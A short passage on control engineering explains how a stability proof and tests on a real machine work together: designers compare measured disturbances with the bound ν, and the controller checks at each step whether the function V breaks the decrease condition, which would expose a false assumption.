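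The proof and tests on the real machine are more useful together. A designer can measure the disturbances on the machine and compare them with ν, instead of testing only whether the machine reaches its target. If the controller measures the full state accurately, it can also compute V at every step. If V ever exceeds (1 − κ)V_prev + ν, where V_prev is its value at the previous step, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, even if the machine still appears to work.
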